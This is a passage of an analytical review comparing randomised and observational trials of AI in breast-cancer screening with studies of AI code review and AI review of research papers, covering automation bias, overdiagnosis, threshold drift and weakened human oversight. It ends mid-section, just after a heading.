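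AI can take several roles in reading mammograms. It can sort the images, so that one radiologist reads the low-risk ones and two read the rest. It can mark suspicious areas for a radiologist to look at. It can replace one of the two readers, or act as a third reader whose result the radiologists don't see until they have given their own. Marking is the oldest role. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, report that the programs of the early 2000s produced many false marks. In a large study of ordinary practice, the programs did not improve accuracy and by some measures reduced it.

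### MASAI: sorting the images and marking them

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI both to sort mammograms by risk and to mark them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A program called Transpara gave each image in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were to switch on the AI's marks only after reading the image themselves.

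The AI was therefore not an independent reader, and the researchers did not intend it to be. They hoped for a "beneficial bias", in which high scores would make radiologists look more carefully and low scores would make them raise fewer false alarms. The two readers in the comparison group were not fully independent either, as Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) describe the double reading as unblinded in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

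| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers, a statistically significant difference, with 44% fewer readings and about the same number of false alarms.

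The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to consider AI-supported screening non-inferior if they could rule out a rate more than 20% above that of double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial narrowly met its standard for non-inferiority but does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The gain in sensitivity was significant.

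The value of that gain depends on what the extra cancers were. Sensitivity in this trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding a harmless cancer raises it as much as finding a dangerous one. The published rates imply about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so most of the 65 extra diagnoses probably have counterparts in the control group that had not yet been detected. Some of these would have been found later. Others might never have harmed the woman, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which exposes her to treatment she didn't need.

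Conti and colleagues raise the concern of overdiagnosis about the in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. AI-supported screening found 68 of them, compared with 45 in the control group. Hernström and colleagues answer that low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase, and that 53 of the 76 extra cancers found at screening were invasive. A position paper by an expert panel, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, also interprets the extra detections as a probable benefit. But the largest increase among the invasive cancers, from 67 to 100, was in the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths. If the AI mainly finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer advanced cancers should appear in later screening rounds.

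### ScreenTrustCAD: three readers who cannot see each other's results

MASAI tested a screening process that combined AI with radiologists, so it cannot show what the AI would have found by itself. Measuring that requires the AI and the radiologists to read the same images separately. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports a study that did this for 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and a program from the company Lunit, which helped fund the study, each read every mammogram without seeing the other results. If any of the three flagged an image, two radiologists who could see the AI's findings discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back.

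| Readers | Images flagged | Women called back | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The main comparison was between the first two rows. The researchers wanted to rule out a loss of more than 15% of cancers when AI replaced one of the two radiologists. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, which made the pairing non-inferior and, by a small margin, superior. AI alone was non-inferior to two radiologists but not superior. Adding AI as a third reader was clearly superior to two radiologists alone, but it led to 46% more images to discuss.

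The row for AI alone still includes work by radiologists, who discussed every image the AI flagged and knew whether their colleagues had flagged it too. Without those discussions, 3,162 women would have been called back instead of 861.

Only women who were called back could have a biopsy, so the study could not count the cancers that all three readers missed. Without a count of these shared errors, the trial can rank combinations of readers but cannot give the sensitivity of any combination. Follow-up of interval cancers should reveal some of the missed cancers.

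### Radiologists who overrule the AI

Automation bias can also affect people who read mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes readers whose accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. The Stockholm discussions show nearly the opposite. Dembrower and colleagues later sorted the flagged images by who had flagged them in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*.

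| Flagged by | Images | Women called back | Of those, had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) |

In each of the first two rows, one reader had flagged the mammogram and the other two had not. The radiologists were three times as likely to act on the flag if it came from a colleague, although the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers. The percentages in the last column exaggerate the contrast, because radiologists who call back only the women with the most suspicious AI flags will find cancer in a larger share of them. It is still unknown how many of the 1,800 AI flags that radiologists dismissed were also cancers. According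 to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, researchers will look into this in the follow-up of interval cancers.

The radiologists in MASAI were also willing to disagree with the AI. They were told to call back every woman whose image was in the AI's top 1% for risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back 38.9% of these women.

A radiologist who readily dismisses the AI's alarms may still read less carefully when it raises none. PRAIM, a large German study, provides some evidence on this.

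### PRAIM: radiologists who choose when to use AI

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The AI program came from Vara, a company where some of the authors work. It tagged more than half of the images as normal before anyone read them. It also showed a "safety net" alert, but only after a radiologist had passed an image that the program had rated highly suspicious.

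Radiologists decided for each image whether to use the program, so the comparison was not randomised. They tended to use it on images that looked easier. The program classified 59% of images in the AI group as normal, compared with 53% in the control group. Before correction, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it. Eisemann and colleagues weighted the images so that the two groups matched in the program's classifications and in which radiologists had read the images. After weighting, the rate was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it, or 17.6% higher with AI.

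More than half of that difference comes from the correction, so the result depends heavily on whether the correction is right. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a difference of 0.8%, close to the expected zero. But the margin of error ran from about −10% to +12%, so some bias could remain.

Ciurescu and colleagues are wary of non-randomised studies for this reason. Five such studies together show a 22% increase in detection, compared with 13% in three randomised or paired trials. Selection would produce this pattern. However, the trials' combined estimate is consistent with anything from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase, and MASAI alone found a larger increase than the non-randomised studies did.

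Overdiagnosis is a more serious concern in PRAIM than in MASAI. In PRAIM, detection of in situ cancers rose by 68%, while the 8% rise in detection of invasive cancers could be due to chance.

The safety net made radiologists reconsider 2,233 images they had just passed. They accepted the alert for 1,077, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer. The second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway. Even so, the result shows how an AI can correct a person's judgement without influencing it beforehand.

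The "normal" tag works the other way round, since radiologists see it first. They spent a median of 16 seconds on images with the tag and 30 seconds on images without a tag or alert. Among women whose images the program considered normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group, where nobody saw the tag. The lower rate in the AI group, just over half that of the control group, could mean that the tag made radiologists less careful, although they sent about 5% of these images for discussion in both groups, which suggests that they were still looking. With so few cancers, chance or the choice of images could also explain the difference.

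### Cancers that one kind of reader tends to miss

An AI reader is most useful if it finds cancers that radiologists miss. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested this in 15,356 German women, using nearly the same version of Transpara as MASAI. Two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result, and any image that the AI scored 10 also went to a discussion.

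The two radiologists found 105 cancers and the AI found another ten. To find those ten, the radiologists discussed 861 more images and called back 149 more women. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were luminal A-like, a type with a relatively good outlook. The AI missed 13 cancers that a radiologist caught, and four of those were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

The AI found 13 of 14 lobular cancers, which can be subtle on a mammogram, while the average radiologist found seven. It found eight of the 12 triple-negative cancers, compared with ten for the average radiologist. In MASAI the pattern was reversed, with AI-supported screening finding fewer lobular cancers than double reading (31 against 40) and more triple-negative ones (16 against six). Together, these results are weak evidence on whether AI and radiologists tend to miss different types of cancer, because the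 numbers are small in both studies and the MASAI results reflect radiologists' decisions as well as the AI's.

Updating an AI program can make it a better substitute for a radiologist without making it better at spotting the cancers that radiologists do not find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one program on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the figure stayed at about 45%.

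### A threshold that no longer fits

Kelly and colleagues, who included Google researchers, evaluated Google's mammography system. They first ran it on images from 115,973 women screened by the British health service in 2015 and 2016. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was slightly lower but within the 5% margin set for non-inferiority. Both sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months, including those found at the next screening. The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers.

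In a simulation, replacing the second reader with AI cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%, but increased the number of disputed images a panel had to settle by 60%. The detection figure included cancers that either reader had flagged before the panel met. If British panels treated the AI's flags as the Stockholm radiologists did, they would dismiss many of them, and the gain in detection would be smaller.

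The researchers then connected the system to 12 London screening sites in 2023, where it read 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care. They had used the older data to set the threshold for flagging an image. The AI flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service, where the first human reader flagged 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where the first reader flagged 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

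The AI could still rank images by risk as well as before, but the range of scores it gave to ordinary images had changed, so the old threshold now produced too many false alarms. One possible cause is the equipment. In the older data, the AI flagged 10.9% of women examined on a newer model of X-ray machine and 6.3% of those examined on its predecessor.

Staff could see this problem within days because it produced false alarms. A shift in the other direction would have made the AI miss more cancers, and the evidence might have taken years to accumulate. Accuracy also varies between places. Across 14 studies, Ciurescu and colleagues found that AI scored a random image with cancer above a random image without it 89% of the time on average, but they estimate the figure in a new programme could be anywhere from 73% to 96%. They recommend testing a system locally before using it.

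*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of 700,000 women at 30 British sites that is testing in practice whether AI can replace the second reader.

### Loss of skill

Radiologists who always work with AI might get worse at reading mammograms without it. The evidence so far comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so other changes in the clinics or their patients may have contributed to the drop.

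MASAI shows no such decline, but it was a poor test because its 16 radiologists all kept practising both with and without AI. They rolled a die before each session to decide which way to read. In the interim results for the first 80,000 women (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), double reading found 5.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 in the final results. Over the same period, the advantage of AI-supported screening grew from 20% to 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the AI, though chance could also explain the change. In a programme that used AI for every image, radiologists would read about 44% fewer images and get no regular practice without it.

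### From mammograms to code and papers

The accuracy of these systems is weak evidence of how well a language model reviews code or a research paper. The version of Transpara in the German third-reader study was trained on more than 200,000 mammograms, including more than 10,000 with biopsy-confirmed cancers, and it answers one question about one kind of image. Language models usually have no comparable record of which programs or papers turned out to be wrong. A language model may also share the author's misconceptions, or have written the work itself. A mammogram has no author, so an AI reader can share errors only with the other readers.

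The methods of these trials are easier to transfer to software review. A software team could hide the AI's comments until the human reviewer has finished, as the Stockholm hospital did, and record which objections people dismissed. It could also randomly assign changes to review with or without AI, then count the faults that users report later, which are the nearest equivalent of interval cancers. That count would be less complete than a cancer registry, because some faults go unnoticed for years and others get fixed without anyone tracing them to the review.

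## AI code review in working software teams

Most software teams adopted AI reviewers without trials like those in breast screening, because coding agents were already producing changes faster than people could read them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that output per engineer at the company tripled in a year and that review became a bottleneck. Its customers had the same problem and skimmed many pull requests instead of reading them carefully.

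*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Automated review overtook human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The study covered one company and had no randomly assigned comparison group, so other changes there may have contributed to these results.

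In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, which publishes for engineering managers, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that ...*). An independent paper, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), similarly finds that large gains from AI in writing code shrink before release because of human bottlenecks, though review is only one of the steps people still do.

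A pull request can also take more work to review when nobody has thought it through. The 239 practitioners surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) did not reject AI-written pull requests on principle. They wanted a limited change, a reason for it, evidence that it works, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. If these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, so the time the author saved becomes work for the reviewer.

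Human review was often limited before AI agents arrived, and it still is, even for code that people write. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests by people and by AI agents in the same open-source projects. People visibly took part in reviewing 30.8% of the human-written pull requests and 30.1% of the AI-written ones. The rest had either no recorded review or comments from AI agents only. Some maintainers probably read and approved changes without commenting, which these counts would miss.

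For many changes, then, the realistic alternative to an AI review is little or no review. An AI reviewer that misses half of the errors would still be an improvement, as long as its comments are worth the time they take and people don't read the code less carefully because of it.

### OpenAI's reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. Its forerunner, CriticGPT, was a model for finding faults in code that OpenAI presented in 2024, but it handled simpler tasks and was not suitable for everyday use.

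Most earlier AI reviewers were given only the changed lines and perhaps a few lines around them. This is fast, but it can miss faults that depend on code in other files. OpenAI's reviewer can open any file in the repository and run the code. Engineers rated GPT-5's reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects, and it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with these abilities than without them. Training the model specifically for review improved the results further.

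The team deliberately gave up some recall for better precision, on the grounds that developers will ignore or switch off a reviewer that wastes their time. A comment should be worth more than it costs:

value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment has an 80% chance of being right about a bug that would take an hour to deal with later. Checking the comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. On average, the comment saves 48 − 10 − 1 = 37 minutes. A comment about a spelling mistake that saves one minute but takes two to check wastes time, even if it is almost certainly right.

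The threshold depends heavily on how serious the bug would be. Under the same assumptions about checking and false alarms, a comment about the one-hour bug is worth making if it has at least a 23% chance of being right, while for a 100-hour bug a 0.25% chance is enough. A reviewer that used the same threshold for every comment would therefore make too many comments about trivial bugs or too few about potentially serious ones.

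The formula assigns a value of zero when the reviewer makes no comment, which is reasonable if people read the code just as carefully either way. But if they take silence as approval, a missed bug does more harm than it would have without the reviewer. The model may also detect a possible fault but leave it out because the comment doesn't seem worth making. Trębacz and colleagues let developers adjust the balance between catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms with written instructions. In contrast, for the automatic checks that OpenAI uses while training models to write code, catching more mistakes matters more than avoiding false alarms.

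Within OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive, although people who ignored a comment may not have reacted to it. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz explains why such figures are hard to interpret. Even experienced engineers whom the team hired to evaluate comments struggled to tell which were right, because they did not maintain the code. A rejected comment is also not always a false alarm. Trębacz dismissed several comments as the code's author, then found after an hour's investigation that they were correct.

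### The same model as author and reviewer

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. Developers changed the code after 46% of review comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. The gap could mean that the comments on Codex's code were worse, or that people put less effort into improving code they hadn't written.

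In a second, more direct test, Trębacz and colleagues collected bugs that an earlier version of the reviewer had found in OpenAI's own code and that people had confirmed. They had the newer reviewer examine the same changes with different amounts of computation. It found a substantial share of the bugs even with little computation, but it consistently found a smaller share in Codex-written code than in human-written code. The share it found in Codex-written code also fell faster as computation was reduced.

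This result could mean that Codex misses some of the same errors when reviewing code as when writing it, but the bugs in its code may also have been harder to spot, as the researchers suggest. Having another company's model review the same changes would help to distinguish between these explanations. If that model also found fewer of the bugs in Codex's code, difficulty would be the more likely cause.

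The test probably overstates the reviewer's recall on all bugs, because it includes only bugs that an earlier version of the reviewer had already found. If both versions of Codex miss the same kind of bug, the test doesn't include it.

Trębacz and colleagues conclude that oversight has not weakened much so far, since the reviewer still prompts code changes about as often on Codex's work as on people's. They also warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, and Trębacz says people at OpenAI have already begun to do so. The team reports that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix. This would be the most useful evidence, but the team gives no figures or comparison group.

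### Anthropic's reviewer

In March 2026 Anthropic released Code Review, which it was already running on nearly all of its own pull requests. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, with more agents assigned to larger changes. They check one another's findings to remove false alarms, then rank what remains by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. A person still decides whether to approve the pull request.

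The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool. Some increase was inevitable, because the tool's purpose is to comment on code. More changes now get some scrutiny, but the figures don't measure how many of the comments were important or how many bugs the tool missed.

Anthropic also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. This is a much weaker standard than OpenAI's, because engineers can ignore a finding without marking it as incorrect. One finding concerned a one-line change to a production service that looked routine but would have broken authentication. The engineer who wrote it said they would not have caught the problem.

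The reviewer finds something in 84% of pull requests that change over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 findings, and in 31% of those that change fewer than 50. The tool probably helps most with long changes, which have more room for bugs and are harder for people to read closely. But on 26 March, 17 days after announcing the tool, Anthropic released the faulty Claude Code change that had passed both human and automated reviews.

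### What developers do with AI comments

Open-source projects keep public records of their code reviews, so researchers who don't sell review tools can track what happens to the comments. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects. Many of the comments included replacement code that developers could accept directly. Developers adopted 16.6% of these suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people.

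However, the AI agents proposed replacement code 88,011 times, compared with 25,673 times for people, so authors adopted about as many suggestions from AI (about 14,600) as from people (about 14,500). Developers also had to deal with some 73,000 AI suggestions that they didn't adopt.

The difference is even larger for suggestions about defects, where authors adopted about 5,500 from AI agents and about 330 from people. People may have found more defects than this count shows, because a human reviewer can describe a problem in words and leave the author to fix it. A language model sorted the comments by subject, and nobody checked whether each supposed defect was real.

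Factors other than the correctness of the suggestions account for some of the gap in adoption rates. Human reviewers often know the change well and may withhold approval until the author responds. A bot usually cannot withhold approval, and ignoring it offends nobody. Some comments from human accounts may also have been written with AI, which would blur the comparison.

Zhong and colleagues counted an AI suggestion as adopted only if it brought the merged code closer to the reviewer's version. They examined 383 suggestions that did not meet this criterion. Of these, 28.7% were wrong or would have broken the code, and 16.4% were unnecessary. But in another 24.0% of cases, the developer fixed the code in a different way, so the AI reviewer may well have pointed out a real problem. In 11.2%, the developer claimed to have fixed the issue, but the researchers found no matching change.

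AI reviewers look much better by a looser measure. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI agents in 341 Python projects and found that someone had marked 71% of the discussions as resolved.

| Comments examined | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer, inside the company | Author changed the code | 52.7% |
| AI agents in 300 projects | Merged code moved towards the suggestion | 16.6% |
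| People in the same projects | Merged code moved towards the suggestion | 56.5% |
| Copilot in Python projects | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor in Python projects | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 67.2% |
| Codex in Python projects | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 54.8% |

A developer can mark a discussion as resolved after fixing the code, after deciding that the comment is wrong, or just to clear the page before merging. Developers can also accept a comment without marking the discussion as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which developers had replied and found that this had happened in 114 of them.

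In another 112 of these discussions, developers explained that the code was intentional. For example, when an agent flagged an alert that was slow to disappear, the developer replied that this was the desired behaviour. In 67 discussions, the comment was factually wrong. Developers dismissed another 11 comments as having little value. A wrong comment may reflect a weak model, but a model often objects to a deliberate choice because nobody had given it the information it needed.

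The tools also comment on different things, so their resolution rates don't rank them by quality. Only 18% of Copilot's resolved comments concerned functional defects, compared with about 88% for Codex and Cursor. Many of Copilot's others were about documentation or alternative approaches. Correcting a sentence of documentation is easier than investigating a possible bug, so a tool can get a high resolution rate by making comments that are easy to accept.

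Cynthia and colleagues found that code authors were more likely to act on a comment if it included replacement code. By their measure, 75.5% of such comments were useful, compared with 64.6% of the others. But features such as length, clarity and the type of explanation predicted usefulness only slightly better than chance. Usefulness seems to depend mainly on the project and the code itself.

Human reviewers also ask questions about the code, which AI reviewers rarely do. In Zhong and colleagues' data, over 95% of AI comments proposed an improvement or reported a defect. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were questions about what the author intended or why the code worked as it did. Such questions can expose a misunderstanding of the task that a review of the code alone might miss. Replacing human review would also remove the discussions in which developers learn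 how their colleagues' code works.

### AI agents reviewing AI-written code

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. CodeRabbit sells a separate reviewer, so it has an interest in making this look like a problem. The practice doesn't necessarily replace human review. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, although 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail.

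Public records show the same practice growing quickly. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 AI-written pull requests on GitHub that an AI agent had also reviewed. The number rose from about 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third. In 84% of the 248,641, the same product was both author and reviewer, and that product was usually Copilot. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found no AI review for 91% of all the AI-written pull requests they identified.

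Some AI products review their own code much more often than others do. Among pull requests that received any AI review, Copilot reviewed nearly all of those it had written, while other companies' products reviewed nearly all of those written by Claude Code. Convenience probably explains much of this, because a team that already pays for one product can often switch on its reviewer without setting up another.

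Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q left an average of 58% to 65% more comments on their own pull requests than on those from other products. Codex left about the same number on both, whereas a product that was lenient towards its own work might be expected to leave fewer comments there. These counts provide almost no evidence about whether a product misses the same kinds of errors when reviewing code as when writing it, because the pull requests differed in size, language and project, and a reviewer can leave many comments and still miss a serious bug.

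The records include only AI reviews, so a person may also have read any of these changes. They also identify products, not models. Two products may run on the same model, and one product may use several, so a review by a different product is not always a cross-model review.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose a controlled test in which researchers plant known defects in realistic pull requests and compare reviewers that use the same model as the code's author, a related model or an unrelated one. This would measure recall, which the public records cannot. However, planted defects may differ from the mistakes models make on their own.

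### Whether AI review reduces the workload

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and a survey of 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of those asked, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. AI review was already common there, and 82% had used AI to review code themselves.

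Of the developers, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their own reviews and 4% thought it had made it worse, while 68% thought it had made their reviews faster and 11% slower. But those who used AI for review reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't.

This doesn't show that AI review adds to the workload, since developers with too many reviews have the most reason to try it. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. AI may also save time on each review while growth in the number of reviews more than offsets the savings. Either way, the survey gives no sign that AI review has solved the workload problem that led people to adopt it.

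Part of the reason may be that AI review creates extra work. Among developers who had seen AI comments on pull requests they were reviewing, 89% had checked whether they were valid or relevant. About half of the developers asked said AI comments were too long or complicated at least half the time, and about as many said the comments missed important issues at least that often.

Nearly half of the developers (46%) also worried, at least half the time, that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. Automation bias gives them good reason to worry. Developers suggested ways to handle most of the main problems with AI review, such as giving the AI the team's own instructions or having it review each change several times, but Newman and colleagues report no useful strategy against over-reliance.

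Most of the developers (71%) said they now focus more on broad questions, such as the design and purpose of a change. Some interviewees did this because they trusted AI to deal with minor faults, others because they no longer had time to read every line. The first group may be using the tools well, but the second may be accepting more risk, and a survey cannot measure how much.

The most popular remedies shift some of the work back to authors. When asked to choose the two most helpful changes apart from AI review, 27% of respondents chose expecting authors to check their own pull requests before asking a colleague. Nearly as many chose giving reviewers more information about what the author intended.

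The survey measured opinions, not errors, and only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers. Developers who feel strongly about AI may have been more likely to respond.

### Why an adopted comment is not a prevented defect

In Zhong and colleagues' data, about 60% of the AI suggestions that authors adopted were improvements to qualities like clarity or style rather than fixes for defects. These improvements can be worth having, but they don't show that AI review makes software more reliable.

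When an AI reviewer finds a real defect, a test or a human reviewer might have caught it anyway. If AI comments lead authors to fix 20 bugs, but 12 of those would have been caught before release without AI, the AI review prevents eight bugs from reaching users. If human reviewers also read less carefully because they expect the AI to catch mistakes, and miss three bugs they would otherwise have found, the net benefit falls to five, though the number of adopted comments would still be 20.

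That record also leaves out bugs that nobody noticed, and in some laboratory experiments AI reviewers accepted about half or more of the faulty changes. A working team learns of missed bugs only when they cause trouble. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, compared with 30% whose organisations track how much AI text they use.

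A randomised trial like those in breast screening could measure the net effect of adding AI to human review. The company running the trial would need to count the faults that reach users after human review with and without AI, and record how serious each fault is and which change caused it. The people who trace the faults should not know which kind of review the change received. The trial should also record how long authors and reviewers spend on each change, including time spent on false alarms.

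In a third group, the AI's comments could stay hidden until the human reviewer has finished, as in the Stockholm screening study. Comparing the AI's findings with the human's would show how much their errors overlap. Comparing this group's human reviews with reviews by people who saw the AI's comments first would show whether the comments make people less careful.

Large software companies already run randomised trials of AI tools in code review. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a trial of a tool that proposes a fix when a reviewer comments on a change. Reviewers who could see these fixes spent 5.5% longer looking at the code, because they felt responsible for checking the AI's work as well as the author's. When the company showed the fixes only to authors and collapsed them for reviewers, the slowdown disappeared. The five-week trial found a problem that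 the tool's designers had wanted to avoid, but it was designed to measure time, not defects.

Defects would take longer to measure because they are much rarer. Suppose 2% of changes cause a fault that someone later traces back to them, and AI review would lower this to 1.5%. The trial would need about 10,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company could supply that many. OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day by October 2025. Reliably tracing faults to the changes that caused them would probably be harder than finding enough changes.

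Randomising individual changes has a drawback, because developers who get used to AI review may become more or less careful with all their work. Randomising whole teams would avoid some of this, but teams differ so much that the trial would need many of them.

The trial should report the total number of faults as well as the rate per change. If AI review lowers the rate from 2% to 1.5% but lets a team merge 200 changes a week instead of 100, the number of faulty changes rises from two a week to three. The team may accept that if the extra changes are valuable, but its users will encounter more bugs.

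## AI review of research papers and proposals

Users may eventually report a bug missed in code review, and a missed cancer may show up before the next screening, but a scientific conference has no comparable way to find out which of its papers were wrong. Experts may also never agree on whether a paper was important enough to publish. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted.

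Human reviewers also overlook plain errors. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues) describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers planted eight weaknesses in a manuscript. Reviewers found two on average, and 16% found none. Agreement with human reviewers is therefore a poor test of an AI reviewer. A better test is to have experts judge each criticism in the reviews.

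### Forty-five scientists judge the criticisms

Kim and Yoon's team did this for 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals had published the human reviews, and the original manuscripts were also public, so the AI reviewers could read the same version as the human reviewers. Three agents, running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, each gave up to five criticisms of a paper. They could open its supplementary files and code, run programs, and search the web except for the publishers' sites.

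Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own subfields. They first judged whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it was at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, had the highest significance rating and came with enough evidence.

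| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated person | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated person | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct criticisms were more significant. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human reviewer, and the other two AI reviewers' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the best human's.

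The AI reviewers probably did better on this measure because they were limited to five criticisms. Human reviews contained 8.8 points on average, and small requests lower a review's average significance even if authors find them useful. In total, the best human reviewers received about twice as many fully positive ratings as GPT-5.2 (544 against 259). The scientists could probably recognise the AI reviews by their format, so their opinions of AI may also have influenced the ratings.

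Two scientists separately rated 908 of the criticisms. They agreed on correctness 86% of the time, but they would have agreed about 80% by chance, because both accepted most criticisms. They agreed only 60% of the time on significance, which had three levels. Small differences between reviewers in the table therefore mean little.

### What each side missed

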